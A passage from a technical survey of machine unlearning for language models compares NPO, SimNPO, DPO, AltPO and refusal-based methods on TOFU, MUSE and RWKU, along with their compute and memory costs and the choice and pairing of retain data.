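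The loss is averaged over the forget set, and $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$. Each fraction compares an answer's probability under the current model with its probability under the frozen copy, $p_0$. The constant $\beta$ sets how quickly the loss responds to these changes. (Some papers write $1/\beta$ in front, which only rescales the loss.)

With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss starts at $20\log 2$, or 13.9, because the model and the frozen copy are identical and both logarithms are zero. If training then raises the refusal's log-probability by 30 nats (natural-log units) and leaves the true answer's unchanged, the loss falls to 0.97. Lowering the true answer's log-probability by 30 nats and leaving the refusal's unchanged would reduce the loss by the same amount. Training can therefore bring the DPO loss close to its minimum by teaching the model to refuse, while making the true answer only slightly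 less probable.

Results on TOFU's 1% split fit this account. In *Replay What Matters*, Llama-2-7B reproduced 99% of the wording of the forget answers before unlearning, while a retrained model reproduced 41%. Refusal training lowered the share to 18%, and DPO with a retain loss lowered it to 26%. Both kept utility at 0.63, but forget quality was only 0.003 for refusal training and 0.007 for DPO. Both models reproduced less of the wording than the retrained model did, so the methods suppressed the answers well without properly removing them.

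Mekala, Dorna and colleagues (2024), in *Alternate Preference Optimization for Unlearning Factual Knowledge in Large Language Models*, attribute some of DPO's problems to the fixed refusals. A refusal is very different from the answer the model would otherwise write, so learning it requires larger changes to the weights. They call this use of DPO "IdkPO" and credit it to Maini and colleagues, but the baseline Maini and colleagues published was plain refusal training, which uses a different loss. Matching the two papers' results by name would therefore compare different methods.

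### From DPO to NPO

NPO treats the forget answer as a rejected answer that has no preferred partner. Deleting the refusal's term from the DPO loss leaves

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma\left(-\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(a\mid q)}{p_0(a\mid q)}\right)=\frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1+\left(\frac{p_\theta(a\mid q)}{p_0(a\mid q)}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

As the answer's probability falls towards zero, the fraction and the loss also approach zero. The gradient ascent loss, $\log p_\theta(a\mid q)$, has no lower bound.

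The two losses are closely related. Write $R$ for $\log\,(p_\theta/p_0)$, so that the NPO loss is $\frac{2}{\beta}\log(1+e^{\beta R})$. When $\beta$ is very small, $e^{\beta R}$ is close to $1+\beta R$, and

$$\frac{2}{\beta}\log(2+\beta R)\approx\frac{2}{\beta}\left(\log 2+\frac{\beta R}{2}\right)=\frac{2\log 2}{\beta}+R$$

The first term does not depend on the weights. The second, $R=\log p_\theta-\log p_0$, equals the gradient ascent loss minus the frozen copy's log-probability, which is fixed. NPO therefore becomes gradient ascent as $\beta$ goes to 0.

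For larger $\beta$, differentiating the loss gives the gradient ascent update multiplied by a weight:

$$\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}}=W\,\nabla\log p_\theta(a\mid q),\qquad W=\frac{2p_\theta^{\beta}}{p_\theta^{\beta}+p_0^{\beta}}=\frac{2}{1+e^{\beta d}}$$

Here $d$ is how far the answer's log-probability has fallen, in nats, since unlearning began. At the start, $d=0$ and $W=1$, the same as gradient ascent. With $\beta=0.1$ and a fall of 20 nats, $W=2/(1+e^2)$, or 0.24. After a fall of 50 nats, $W$ is 0.013.

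A fall of 20 nats divides the probability of the whole answer by almost 500 million, but the change per token is much smaller. An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so in a 20-token answer the fall averages one nat per token. The table shows the effect on an answer whose typical token probability starts at 0.99. The last two columns are for the case where each step of gradient ascent lowers the log-probability by 1 nat and each step of NPO lowers it by $W$ nats.

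| Fall in log-probability | Typical token probability | NPO weight | Gradient ascent steps | NPO steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 20 | about 40 |
| 50 | 0.08 | 0.013 | 50 | about 760 |
| 100 | 0.007 | 0.00009 | 100 | about 110,000 |

The weight also changes which examples affect an update most. In gradient ascent, these are the answers that the model has already forgotten. NPO gives those answers a low weight, so most of the update comes from answers that the model has not yet forgotten.

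NPO's push fades gradually and never quite reaches zero. The loss doesn't include how likely the answer would be under the retrained model, so the developer can only hope the push weakens at about the right level. On TOFU's 5% split, Fan and colleagues' retrained model gives the forget answers a typical token probability of about 0.15. For a 20-token answer that starts at 0.99, $\beta=0.1$ happens to suit this level well, since the weight there is about 0.05. A much longer answer would lose most of its push at a higher token probability.

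### How slowly NPO moves away from the original model

Zhang and colleagues prove a version of this slowdown for logistic regression with two classes. After $t$ steps of size $\eta$ on $n$ forget examples, the distance from the original model grows as

$$\text{gradient ascent: }\ \frac{\eta t}{\sqrt{n}}\qquad\qquad\text{NPO: }\ \sqrt{n}\,\log\left(1+c\,\frac{\eta t}{n}\right)$$

up to constant factors, where $c$ is another constant. The distance measures how much the model's scores on the forget examples have changed. Because a logarithm grows so slowly, Zhang and colleagues describe NPO's drift as exponentially slower.

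The theorem assumes that there are no more forget examples than input dimensions and that the examples are linearly independent. Their lengths must lie between two positive limits, and the starting weights must be bounded. Any two different examples must be nearly perpendicular, with an inner product of at most a constant divided by $n$. For NPO, the step size can be at most 1. Training uses plain gradient descent on the forget set, with no retain loss.

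TOFU's answers are far from perpendicular, since they share many words and sentence patterns. The optimiser may matter even more, because AdamW keeps its steps similar in size and so should partly cancel the slowdown if NPO's weight shrinks for the whole forget set at once. A retain loss changes this, because its gradients don't shrink along with NPO's and so make up a growing share of each update. This may help explain why, in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the retain loss mattered more when the forget set was larger.

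They also tested the losses on a small classifier with 200 forget and 1,000 retain examples. On the retain set, gradient ascent kept moving away from the retrained model even with a retain loss, while NPO and DPO with a retain loss moved away slowly and then stopped. On the forget set, every method came very close to the retrained model except the counterpart of refusal training, which replaced the forget labels with coin flips.

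### Forgetting up to 90% of TOFU

When Zhang and colleagues published NPO in 2024, its TOFU results were a clear advance. On the 1% split, all three versions (alone, with a retain loss and with a KL penalty) reached nearly perfect forget quality. On the 5% split, only NPO-based methods reached a forget quality above 0.05. On the 10% split, only NPO with a retain loss did so while preserving most of the model's utility.

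The retain loss also improved forgetting. On the 10% split, forget quality rose as the weight on the retain loss increased from 0 to 2, then fell when the weight reached 5. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the retain loss preserves the usual sentence patterns while NPO removes the facts, so the model produces normal sentences with wrong details, as a retrained model would.

They then enlarged the forget set well beyond TOFU's splits. NPO with a retain loss was again the only method to pass 0.05 when forgetting 20% or 30% of the authors. At 50%, it reached only about 0.001 until they raised the retain weight to 5, and at 90% it needed a weight of 12. With these weights, both runs passed 0.05 and kept utility above 0.55.

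The largest runs are less conclusive than they appear from these numbers, and are best read as a stress test of the loss. TOFU provides the paraphrased and wrong answers needed for the forget set's truth ratio only for its standard splits, so Zhang and colleagues measured forget quality on the usual 10% of questions, whatever the size of the forget set. Unlearning also processed more examples than retraining. Ten passes over half of TOFU cover 20,000 forget examples, before counting any retain examples, while retraining for five passes over the other half covers 10,000.

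### SimNPO: the same brake without a frozen copy

NPO measures forgetting relative to each answer's probability under the original model. Fan and colleagues argue that this treats easy and hard answers wrongly, a problem they call reference model bias. Suppose two answers of equal length have log-probabilities of −2 and −30 under the original model, and both should end at −40. With $\beta=0.1$, the first answer's weight has dropped to 0.04 when it reaches −40, while the second's is still 0.54, so the second continues past the target. NPO therefore pushes the well-memorised answer less strongly near the target, even though that answer has further to go.

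Their alternative, SimNPO, removes the frozen copy and divides the log-probability by the answer's length:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimNPO}}=-\frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma\left(-\frac{\beta}{|a|}\log p_\theta(a\mid q)-\gamma\right)$$

The margin $\gamma$ is normally 0, since larger values cost utility. The weight on the gradient ascent update becomes

$$W'=\frac{1}{|a|}\cdot\frac{2\bar p^{\,\beta}}{1+\bar p^{\,\beta}}$$

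where $\bar p$ is the typical token probability, $p_\theta(a\mid q)^{1/|a|}$. With $\beta=2.5$, the second factor is 0.99 when $\bar p=0.99$ and 0.14 when $\bar p=0.36$. An answer that was never likely gets a weak push from the first step, whereas NPO starts every answer at a weight of 1.

Fan and colleagues tested this argument by training the original model on only half of TOFU's 5% forget set, then unlearning both halves. NPO's forget quality was 0.00 on the memorised half and 0.47 on the half left out of training. SimNPO reached 0.70 on both and kept more utility (0.57 against 0.49). The experiment isolates the effect well, although few developers would need to unlearn data that the model was never trained on.

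The evidence on length is weaker. NPO scored 0.58 on the shorter half of the forget answers and 0.81 on the longer half, both far above 0.05. Gradient difference also forgot more successfully when Fan and colleagues divided each forget answer's gradient by its length, which is better evidence.

The next table gives forget quality and then model utility on TOFU, where the original model has a utility of 0.62.

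| | 5% split | 10% split |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | 2 × 10⁻⁹ / 0.57 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ / 0.54 |
| NPO with a retain loss | 0.79 / 0.57 | 0.29 / 0.55 |
| SimNPO with a retain loss | 0.99 / 0.58 | 0.45 / 0.62 |

On the 5% split, the difference between 0.79 and 0.99 corresponds to only a few of the 200 questions. The difference in utility on the 10% split is more convincing. Fan and colleagues searched over settings for both methods, so tuning alone probably doesn't explain it.

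SimNPO improved on NPO outside TOFU too, but neither preserved other knowledge well. On WMDP biology, both lowered accuracy from 65% to 26%. MMLU accuracy fell from 59% to 44% with NPO and to 48% with SimNPO. RMU, which changes only three layers, kept MMLU accuracy at 57% but lowered biology accuracy only to 32%. On MUSE's news articles, both NPO and SimNPO were much better at stopping recitation than at removing the facts. NPO cut the score for reciting the text from 58 to 2.5, well below the retrained model's 21. The score for answering questions about the same articles fell only from 63 to 57 with NPO and to 45 with SimNPO, compared with 33 for the retrained model.

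Because SimNPO doesn't use a frozen copy, its forget loss also does nothing to keep the model near the original. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) reports that the model often drifts away and loses much of its utility, even with a retain loss. In *Replay What Matters*, SimNPO without a retain loss reduced the score for retained knowledge on MUSE's books from 55 to 0, while with an ordinary retain loss the score was 65. Papers differ on whether SimNPO includes a retain loss. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) describes it as working without an explicit retain objective, but Fan and colleagues used one in their main experiments.

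### AltPO: a plausible wrong answer for every question

A model retrained without any text about an author will often answer questions about that author with a guess. AltPO, by Mekala and colleagues, trains the model to do something similar. It uses the DPO loss with the true answer as the rejected response and a plausible wrong answer, instead of a refusal, as the preferred one. It also adds a retain loss.

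To create these answers, Mekala and colleagues show the original model a forget question with its true answer and ask for another version with different but plausible facts. For example, the father of Hsiao Yun-Hwa, one of TOFU's fictitious authors, is a civil engineer, and the alternatives make him a florist, a chef, a dentist or an audiologist. AltPO uses five alternatives per question so that the model doesn't just memorise a new fact. It makes two passes over this larger set, while the other methods make ten over the original, to keep the amount of training equal.

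An ablation on the 10% split shows what each part contributes. "Sensible answers" is the share of replies to forget questions that GPT-4o mini judged coherent and consistent with the question. A clear refusal counts as sensible.

| Forget loss | Forget quality | Model utility | Sensible answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| DPO with refusals | 0.37 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Ordinary training on alternatives | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.63 | 0.87 |
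| Ordinary training on alternatives, plus gradient ascent on true answers | 0.14 | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| AltPO | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.88 |

Training only on alternative answers produced fluent wrong answers but hardly changed forget quality. Refusal training has the same weakness, because learning a new answer does not displace the old one unless training also makes the old one less likely. Adding gradient ascent made the old answers less likely but spoiled many of the model's outputs, and AltPO's DPO loss largely avoided that damage.

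Forget quality varied unevenly with the number of alternatives. It was 0.06 with one, 0.10 with two, 0.74 with five and 0.25 with ten, so the high score with five may be partly luck. Alternatives from a Llama model that had not been trained on TOFU worked about as well (0.71), which is useful because a model trained on the forget set might include true details in the alternatives it generates.

AltPO can also create misinformation. Inventing a job for a fictitious author is harmless, but the same training on a real person's data would teach the model false statements about that person. Mekala and colleagues acknowledge the risk of confident wrong answers and suggest filtering out replies the model is unsure of. Training on more alternatives makes the model less confident, with the probability it assigns to its own replies falling from 0.87 with one alternative to 0.65 with ten. AltPO is also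 designed for questions and answers, and would need changes to unlearn articles or books.

### Refusals, inventions and gibberish

Fan and colleagues print several models' replies to the same forget questions. One question is about the parents of Hina Ameen, whose father is an estate agent and mother a doctor. The retrained model incorrectly gives their jobs as journalist and schoolteacher. The SimNPO and NPO models both incorrectly give research scientist and counsellor, but the NPO model continues with a German word and a remark about telling professionals apart. Both unlearned models mostly repeat the word "running" when asked for examples of another author's writing style.

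Zhang and colleagues had described NPO's output more favourably, as fluent sentences with the right form and the wrong facts. Printed samples aren't enough to settle this, but Mekala and colleagues tuned every method and then measured the share of sensible answers over whole forget sets. The table gives their results.

| | 1% split | 5% split | 10% split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 0.97 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
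| Gradient difference | 0.05 | 0.51 | 0.01 |
| NPO | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| DPO with refusals | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| AltPO | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.86 |

The paper gives two figures for NPO on the 10% split, 0.20 in this comparison and 0.52 in the ablation, both lower than the scores of AltPO and DPO. One printed NPO reply, to a question about a father's profession, is a string of word fragments. DPO was perfect on the smallest split, but a third of its answers failed on the larger ones. One printed DPO sample reads "hh alloof. hopefully." AltPO never produced nonsense, according to Mekala and colleagues, and lost points mainly by slightly changing people's names.

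Nonsensical replies can also reveal what the operator wanted to hide. Mekala and colleagues scored how clean each reply looked and used a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare these scores with the retrained model's. On the 10% split, the p-value was about 10⁻¹³ for NPO and 0.92 for AltPO. NPO's forget quality in the same experiment was 0.68, so a model that passes TOFU's main test can still be easy to tell apart from the retrained model by its text. AltPO also had this problem on the smaller Llama-3.2-3B, where its p-value was 3 × 10⁻⁵.

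### NPO as a baseline in 2025 and 2026

Newer papers mostly use NPO as a baseline, and its rank depends on the test. In the tuned 2025 comparison by Dorna and colleagues, NPO ranked below gradient difference, though that ranking did not penalise excessive forgetting. On TOFU's 1% split, *Replay What Matters* (2026) reports nearly identical results for NPO with a retain loss (forget quality 0.003, utility 0.60) and plain gradient ascent (0.007 and 0.60), whereas Zhang and colleagues had found almost perfect forgetting on this split. A short training run could explain the difference, since NPO's weight is close to 1 in the first few updates and the two methods behave alike during that period.

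The main competitor in *Replay What Matters* is RULE, a more elaborate form of refusal training. It first trains the model on refusals, then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model generates its own responses and is rewarded for refusing questions about the forgotten subject and answering questions about similar subjects. ReRULE, the paper's own method, stores low-scoring responses from early in training and reuses them later.

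The next table covers RWKU, where Llama-3-8B has to forget famous people. The first and last columns measure how closely the model's answers match the reference answers. "Naturalness" rates how readable, helpful and truthful its replies are to questions about those people.

| | Forgotten people (lower is better) | Naturalness | Neighbouring subjects (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 76.9 | 70.6 | 87.6 |
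| Gradient ascent | 68.4 | 40.7 | 79.8 |
| NPO with a KL penalty | 45.4 | 72.8 | 77.6 |
| SimNPO with a KL penalty | 41.5 | 36.9 | 77.1 |
| Refusal training only | 57.1 | 73.4 | 77.4 |
| RULE | 27.7 | 89.1 | 73.7 |
| ReRULE | 24.2 | 82.1 | 74.1 |

Reinforcement learning made refusal training much more effective but lowered scores on neighbouring subjects by about three points. However, the scoring favours refusals, because a refusal shares few words with the reference answer and "I don't know" is more truthful than an invented biography. RWKU has no retrained model for comparison, so these results rank the methods by how well they suppress knowledge and give little evidence of whether they remove it.

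On MUSE's books, the ranking of the methods changes if retaining knowledge matters more than forgetting. ReRULE lowered the score for knowledge of the forgotten books from 64 to 1 and scored 56 on retained knowledge. SimNPO with an ordinary retain loss scored 23 on forgotten knowledge and 65 on retained knowledge, while NPO with a KL penalty scored 45 and 67.

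## Compute, retain data and access that each method needs

The access, data and compute that a method needs determine who can use it, but scores for forgetting and utility don't measure these requirements. NPO with a retain loss needs the model's weights, a retain set and enough GPU memory for training, while an instruction needs only control of the prompt. The table lists the requirements of each family. Compute is given in arithmetic operations for a model with $N$ parameters in the worked example below, and M stands for million.

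| Family | Operator must control | Forget data | Retain data | Written answers | Frozen copy | One-time cost | Added cost per query | When requests accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Prompt | Names or a description | None | None | No | None | 100N | The list of subjects grows |
| ICUL | Prompt | Examples, in every query | Examples, in every query | Wrong labels | No | None | 2,000N | The prompt grows |
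| Keyword filter | Traffic | Names | None | A fixed refusal | No | Almost none | Almost none | The list of names grows |
| Trained filter | Traffic | Examples | Examples | A fixed refusal | No | Training a classifier | One run of the classifier | The classifier needs retraining |
| Gradient ascent | Weights | Examples | None | None | No | 1.2M N | None | Another training run |
| Gradient difference | Weights | Examples | Examples | None | No | 2.4M N | None | Another training run |
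| KL minimisation | Weights | Examples | Examples | None | Yes | 2.8M N | None | Another training run |
| Refusal training | Weights | Questions only | Examples | Refusals | No | 2.4M N | None | Another training run |
| DPO with a retain loss | Weights | Examples | Examples | Refusals or plausible wrong answers | Yes | 4.4M N | None | Another training run |
| NPO with a retain loss | Weights | Examples | Examples | None | Yes | 2.8M N | None | Another training run |

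DPO needs the most compute because the model and the frozen copy both process two answers to every forget question. Refusals are short, so the actual amount is somewhat lower than this count suggests. Refusal training never uses the true answers, so a developer can delete them before training starts.

NPO and DPO use only the frozen copy's log-probability for each fixed answer, which is a single number, so the developer can compute these numbers once and then delete the copy from memory. KL minimisation needs the copy's predictions for the whole vocabulary at every position. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, storing these predictions for the worked example would take about 13 GB, roughly as much as a copy of a 7-billion-parameter model.

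Prompts and filters use more retain data than the table shows. ECO's classifier, GUARD-IT's forget direction and CAP's prefix writer depend on examples from outside the forget set. Even a one-line instruction needs to be tested on some ordinary questions to check that it doesn't make the model's answers worse.

### A break-even calculation

Weight-based methods require extra compute once, while a prompt adds compute to every query. By a common rule of thumb, a model with $N$ parameters needs about $2N$ operations to process a token and $6N$ to train on it, because computing the gradients takes another $4N$.

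Take TOFU's largest forget set, with 400 question-answer pairs, and suppose that each pair has 100 tokens. Five passes cover 200,000 tokens. Gradient difference adds as many retain tokens, and KL minimisation also runs the frozen copy on them:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{gradient ascent:}\quad & 200{,}000\times 6N = 1.2\text{ million }N\\
\text{gradient difference:}\quad & 400{,}000\times 6N = 2.4\text{ million }N\\
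\text{KL minimisation:}\quad & 2.4\text{ million }N + 200{,}000\times 2N = 2.8\text{ million }N
\end{aligned}$$

A 50-token instruction adds $50 \times 2N = 100N$ FLOPs to each query, and a 1,000-token in-context prompt adds $2{,}000N$. The next table shows the number of queries after which the prompt becomes the option that uses more compute.

| | Gradient ascent | Gradient difference | KL minimisation |
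|---|---|---|---|
| 50-token instruction | 12,000 | 24,000 | 28,000 |
| 1,000-token in-context prompt | 600 | 1,200 | 1,400 |

The calculation assumes that the developer trains all the weights, already knows good settings and needs only one run. It also counts an operation in training the same as one in answering, assumes that answers are the same length with and without the prompt, and ignores the extra compute needed for attention over a longer context.

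Prompt caching greatly reduces the compute that a prompt adds. If the prefix is the same for every query, the server can process it once and store the keys and values, the vectors that later tokens use in attention. Each new token must still attend to the stored prefix. In a model shaped like Llama-2-7B, with 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, attending to 1,000 extra positions takes about 0.5 billion operations per token, compared with about 13.5 billion for processing the token itself. For a question and answer totaling 100 tokens, the in-context prompt then adds about 52 billion operations instead of 13,500 billion. Its total compute exceeds that of gradient ascent after roughly 150,000 queries instead of 600, and that of the 50-token instruction does so after about 3 million. The cache for the longer prompt needs about half a gigabyte of memory.

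Caching helps much less when the prefix changes with the question, as in CAP and ICCU. ICUL can benefit from caching if the operator uses the same correctly labelled examples for every query.

All these methods need little compute at TOFU's scale. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the gradient ascent run takes about 8 × 10¹⁵ operations, or less than two minutes on a GPU that performs 10¹⁴ per second. Retraining on the other 3,600 pairs would take 10.8 million $N$ operations, only four and a half times as many as gradient difference. The case for unlearning is much stronger when the data to be forgotten comes from pretraining. A pretraining run over 2 trillion tokens takes 12 trillion $N$ operations, ten million times as many as the gradient ascent run.

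### Measured time and memory

*BLADE* reports the training time and peak memory of several methods on a single H100 GPU. Each method in the next table ran for ten passes over the data, except BLADE, which stops when its forget loss levels off. KnowUndo is a benchmark of copyrighted text and private data. Each cell gives training time in minutes, then peak memory in gigabytes.

| | Gradient ascent | Gradient difference | NPO | SimNPO | BLADE |
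|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU 10%, 1B model | 1.1 / 18.4 | 2.2 / 23.6 | 5.9 / 29.2 | 4.1 / 24.7 | 12.8 / 12.2 |
| TOFU 10%, 3B model | 3.3 / 39.7 | 15.4 / 40.7 | 23.9 / 47.0 | 20.6 / 40.7 | 38.2 / 13.4 |
| MUSE books, 7B model | 22.2 / 79.2 | 42.6 / 39.5 | 93.8 / 79.2 | 80.8 / 79.2 | 111.7 / 19.3 |
| MUSE news, 7B model | 59.4 / 79.2 | 102.8 / 39.5 | 119.3 / 79.2 | 104.8 / 79.2 | 133.5 / 19.3 |
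| KnowUndo copyright, 7B model | 6.7 / 77.3 | 40.2 / 39.5 | 35.5 / 79.2 | 13.9 / 78.2 | 43.5 / 14.5 |

Gradient difference took twice as long as gradient ascent on the smallest model, which matches the operation count, but 4.7 times as long on the 3B model. SimNPO should need about as much compute as gradient difference, but it took nearly twice as long in the first row and about a third as long in the last. These differences probably come from how each run was set up, such as how many examples the GPU processed at once, so the times don't give a reliable ranking of the methods.

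The memory figures for the 7B models are also puzzling, because gradient difference is listed as using half the memory of gradient ascent, even though it does everything gradient ascent does and more. With AdamW and two bytes per number, a model of this size needs about 54 GB for its weights, gradients and the optimiser's two running averages. The 39.5 GB runs must have moved some of this off the GPU, compressed it or used a different optimiser.

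BLADE uses little memory because it trains only adapters. Gradient difference and NPO can save memory the same way, so comparing BLADE with adapters to these methods without them partly measures the effect of the adapters. Adapters also make a separate frozen copy of the model unnecessary, since switching them off restores the original. But anyone who has the weights and can remove the adapters can also recover the forgotten knowledge.

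BLADE trades speed for low memory use. The paper describes it as roughly 1.5 to 2 times slower than most baselines, but on the 1B model it took almost 12 times as long as gradient ascent and 6 times as long as gradient difference.

Pawelczyk and colleagues compared the memory use and answering time of ICUL and gradient ascent on Llama-2-7B. ICUL ran on a GPU with 32 GB of memory, while gradient ascent needed one with 80 GB. Measured peak memory use was 30 to 34 GB for ICUL and 65 to 69 GB for gradient ascent.

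ICUL takes extra time when the model answers queries. After gradient ascent, one query took 0.40 seconds however many examples the model had unlearned. With ICUL, it took 0.42 seconds for 1 deletion, 0.57 for 5, 0.99 for 10 and 1.64 for 20. At 20 deletions, a thousand queries take about 20 minutes longer with ICUL than after gradient ascent.

### TOFU's limit on computation

Maini and colleagues require that the compute used for unlearning grow only in proportion to the size of the forget set. This rules out retraining, which needs compute that depends mainly on the size of the retain set. It is also why they sample one retain example for each forget example.

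The rule limits how much of the retain set a method can use. Bushipaka, Passaro and Cucinotta (2026), in *Standard vs. Modular Sampling*, point out that five passes over the largest forget set cover at most 2,000 of the 3,600 retain examples. If each pass uses a new random selection, the expected number of different examples is about 1,600. On the 1% split, training covers at most 200 of the 3,960 retain examples. A method can therefore damage answers about many retained authors that it never trained on.

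Using every retain example in each pass would break the rule and could also defeat the purpose of unlearning. If each of the 3,600 retain examples were paired with a forget example, five passes would take 21.6 million $N$ of compute, twice as much as retraining.

The rule limits only how fast the work grows, so a method that used 100 retain examples for every forget example would still comply. It also excludes the compute used to answer queries. ICUL needs no unlearning run, but its total compute grows with the number of deletions multiplied by the number of queries.

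### Who has retain data and what can replace it

TOFU gives the developer the exact retain set, but Maini and colleagues expect a suitable one to be hard to find in real applications. A company that fine-tuned a model on its own records probably still has them. The developer of a pretrained model has far too much other training data to use in full and must choose a sample. Someone who downloads an open model usually has none of its training data, as Eldan and Russinovich found with Llama.

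The usual substitute is other text that the model should still handle well. Li and colleagues used Wikipedia for WMDP. Bushipaka and colleagues used questions about Wikipedia pages, some of which they chose by prompting a larger Llama model to name people with similar professions. Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, generated retain questions with Gemini 3 Pro and checked them by hand.

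Substitute retain data may contain facts that the original model never knew. Ordinary training then teaches these facts instead of preserving existing knowledge. In one of Peleg and colleagues' experiments, Llama-3.2-3B initially answered 28% of the retain questions used in training. After NPO with a retain loss, it answered 77% of them, but its accuracy on unseen questions about similarly close topics fell from 36% to 21%. With gradient difference, accuracy rose to 45% on the training questions and fell to 14% on the unseen ones. Scoring only the training questions would have shown an improvement in both cases.

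RMU and JensUn (which trains the model towards refusals) keep the model close to the original on the retain set instead of teaching it the reference answers. Models trained with either method stayed near their starting level on both the training questions and unseen ones. This suggests that the retain term in KL minimisation may suit substitute data better than the one in gradient difference, although the experiment did not include KL minimisation.

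### How close the retain set should be to the forget set

Maini and colleagues suggest that text close in meaning to the forget set would make a good retain set. Peleg and colleagues tested a version of this idea with a dataset called SUITE. One of its forget topics is the 1986 Challenger disaster. The closest retain questions are about the shuttle Challenger, such as the year of its first flight. Progressively more distant questions are about the shuttle Columbia and then other accidents. SUITE also has retain questions that share only a sentence pattern with the forget set (how long Usain Bolt took to run 100 metres) or only a word (the depth of the Challenger Deep).

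Peleg and colleagues trained each method once on a coarse version of the data and once on the full version. The coarse version leaves out the closest retain questions and those that share only a pattern or a word. In the table, "known" is the percentage of forget facts that the model still revealed in answer to at least one test question, and "retained" is the percentage of retain questions it answered correctly. None of these retain questions appeared in training. JensUn++ is their own method.

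| | Coarse data: known | Coarse data: retained | Full data: known | Full data: retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 100 | 51.1 | 100 | 51.1 |
| Gradient difference | 16 | 23.8 | 4 | 45.2 |
| NPO | 96 | 40.8 | 12 | 39.8 |
| RMU | 100 | 46.9 | 100 | 49.8 |
| JensUn++ | 4 | 47.1 | 0 | 50.5 |

Gradient difference improved the most, from the worst retained score to within six points of the original model. After training on the coarse data, models trained with most methods failed even when asked which letter is the first to appear a second time in the word "Challenger". The coarse data used that word only in forget questions, so the models had learned to react to the word itself.

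The comparison does not isolate the effect of retain data because the full version also adds reverse forget questions, which give the fact and ask for the event. These questions probably explain most of NPO's improvement in forgetting. With NPO, the share of facts revealed by reverse questions fell from 92% after training on the coarse data to 0% after training on the full data, while the share revealed by direct questions fell only from 16% to 8%. NPO's retained score fell by a point, although Peleg and colleagues conclude that forgetting and retention both improved for every method except RMU.

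Bushipaka and colleagues studied the choice of retain data with 98 questions about 20 little-known people. For Benedetto Varchi, a historian born in Florence, questions about Florence are direct neighbours because his biography links to the city, while questions about other historians of his period are indirect neighbours. All the retain sets also contained 293 general questions.

The experiments used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned on all the questions before unlearning. The forgetting score combines measures of wording, probability and similarity of meaning, and rises as the model's answers move away from the reference answers. The utility score combines the same measures on separate test questions. The original model scored 0.30 for forgetting and 0.73 for utility. Each table cell gives the forgetting score, then the utility score.

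| Retain set | Gradient difference | DPO | NPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct neighbours (657 questions) | 0.96 / 0.34 | 0.57 / 0.76 | 0.71 / 0.69 |
| Indirect neighbours (1,437) | 0.89 / 0.65 | 0.71 / 0.77 | 0.60 / 0.78 |
| Equal numbers of both | 0.97 / 0.55 | 0.57 / 0.79 | 0.61 / 0.74 |
| All 1,801 | 0.97 / 0.65 | 0.70 / 0.80 | 0.63 / 0.78 |

Indirect neighbours preserved more utility than direct ones for all three losses. But the indirect set was more than twice as large, and the runs repeated the forget questions until they had used every retain question, so the model also trained on more than twice as many forget examples. We therefore can't tell whether the difference came from closeness, set size or training length. Bushipaka and colleagues recommend a diverse retain set, but an equal mixture of the two types did not beat both single types on both scores for any of the losses. The full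 set did better, especially for gradient difference, but it was also the largest.

A retain set that closely resembles the forget set may also make unlearning harder. In MUSE's news data, both sets are BBC articles, and their similarity on a measure of shared vocabulary is 0.96, compared with 0.39 for the books. Most methods scored lower on news than on books, and *BLADE* attributes this to the overlap. But the retrained model's combined score was also lower on news (0.66 against 0.74), so overlap probably isn't the only reason. The vocabulary measure also depends on sample size. It rises from 0.17 to 0.45 between TOFU's smallest and largest forget sets, although the same generator produced all of TOFU's authors.

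### Pairing forget and retain examples

Each update usually combines some forget examples with some retain examples. Bushipaka and colleagues compared several ways of choosing them:

- **One to one.** Each forget example gets one retain example, either the same one in every pass or a new random one.
- **Cyclic.** The method goes through the whole retain set and repeats the forget examples as often as necessary, without matching their subjects.
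- **By person (MELU).** This is cyclic too, but a question about Varchi comes only with retain questions related to him. General questions get a random forget example.

| | Gradient difference | DPO | NPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| One to one, random | 0.35 / 0.73 | 0.36 / 0.71 | 0.35 / 0.72 |
| Cyclic | 0.97 / 0.65 | 0.70 / 0.80 | 0.63 / 0.78 |
| By person | 0.89 / 0.70 | 0.82 / 0.79 | 0.65 / 0.79 |

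Most of the apparent advantage of cyclic sampling over one-to-one sampling in Bushipaka and colleagues' experiments comes from longer training. They conclude that one-to-one sampling is ineffective, but they compared runs of four passes each, and a cyclic pass contains 1,801 forget examples while a one-to-one pass contains 98. With eight examples per batch, four passes give about 900 updates for cyclic sampling and 49 for one-to-one. When they continued one-to-one DPO for 100 passes, it reached 0.79 for forgetting and 0.78 for utility, almost the same as pairing by person. That run used 9,800 forget examples, compared with about 7,200 for four passes by person.

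The comparison between cyclic sampling and pairing by person is fairer, since both use the same number of examples. Pairing by person clearly helped DPO and made almost no difference to NPO. With gradient difference, pairing by person led the model to keep more utility but forget less. Bushipaka and colleagues suggest that related examples make the gradients less erratic, but they did not test this.

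Peleg and colleagues match retain questions to forget questions by format rather than subject. They pair a paraphrased forget question with a paraphrased retain question, and a fill-in-the-blank forget question with a fill-in-the-blank retain question. This should stop the model from using the format to decide what to forget. They report that this matching improved every method, and they used it throughout their comparison.

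### Unlearning without a retain set

Wang, Zi and colleagues (2024), in *RKLD*, replace the retain set with a second model. They train a copy of the original model further on the forget set and look for tokens that become more likely. They then build a "teacher" that lowers the scores of only those tokens:

$$z_{\text{teacher}} = z_0-\alpha\max(0,\,z_+-z_0)$$

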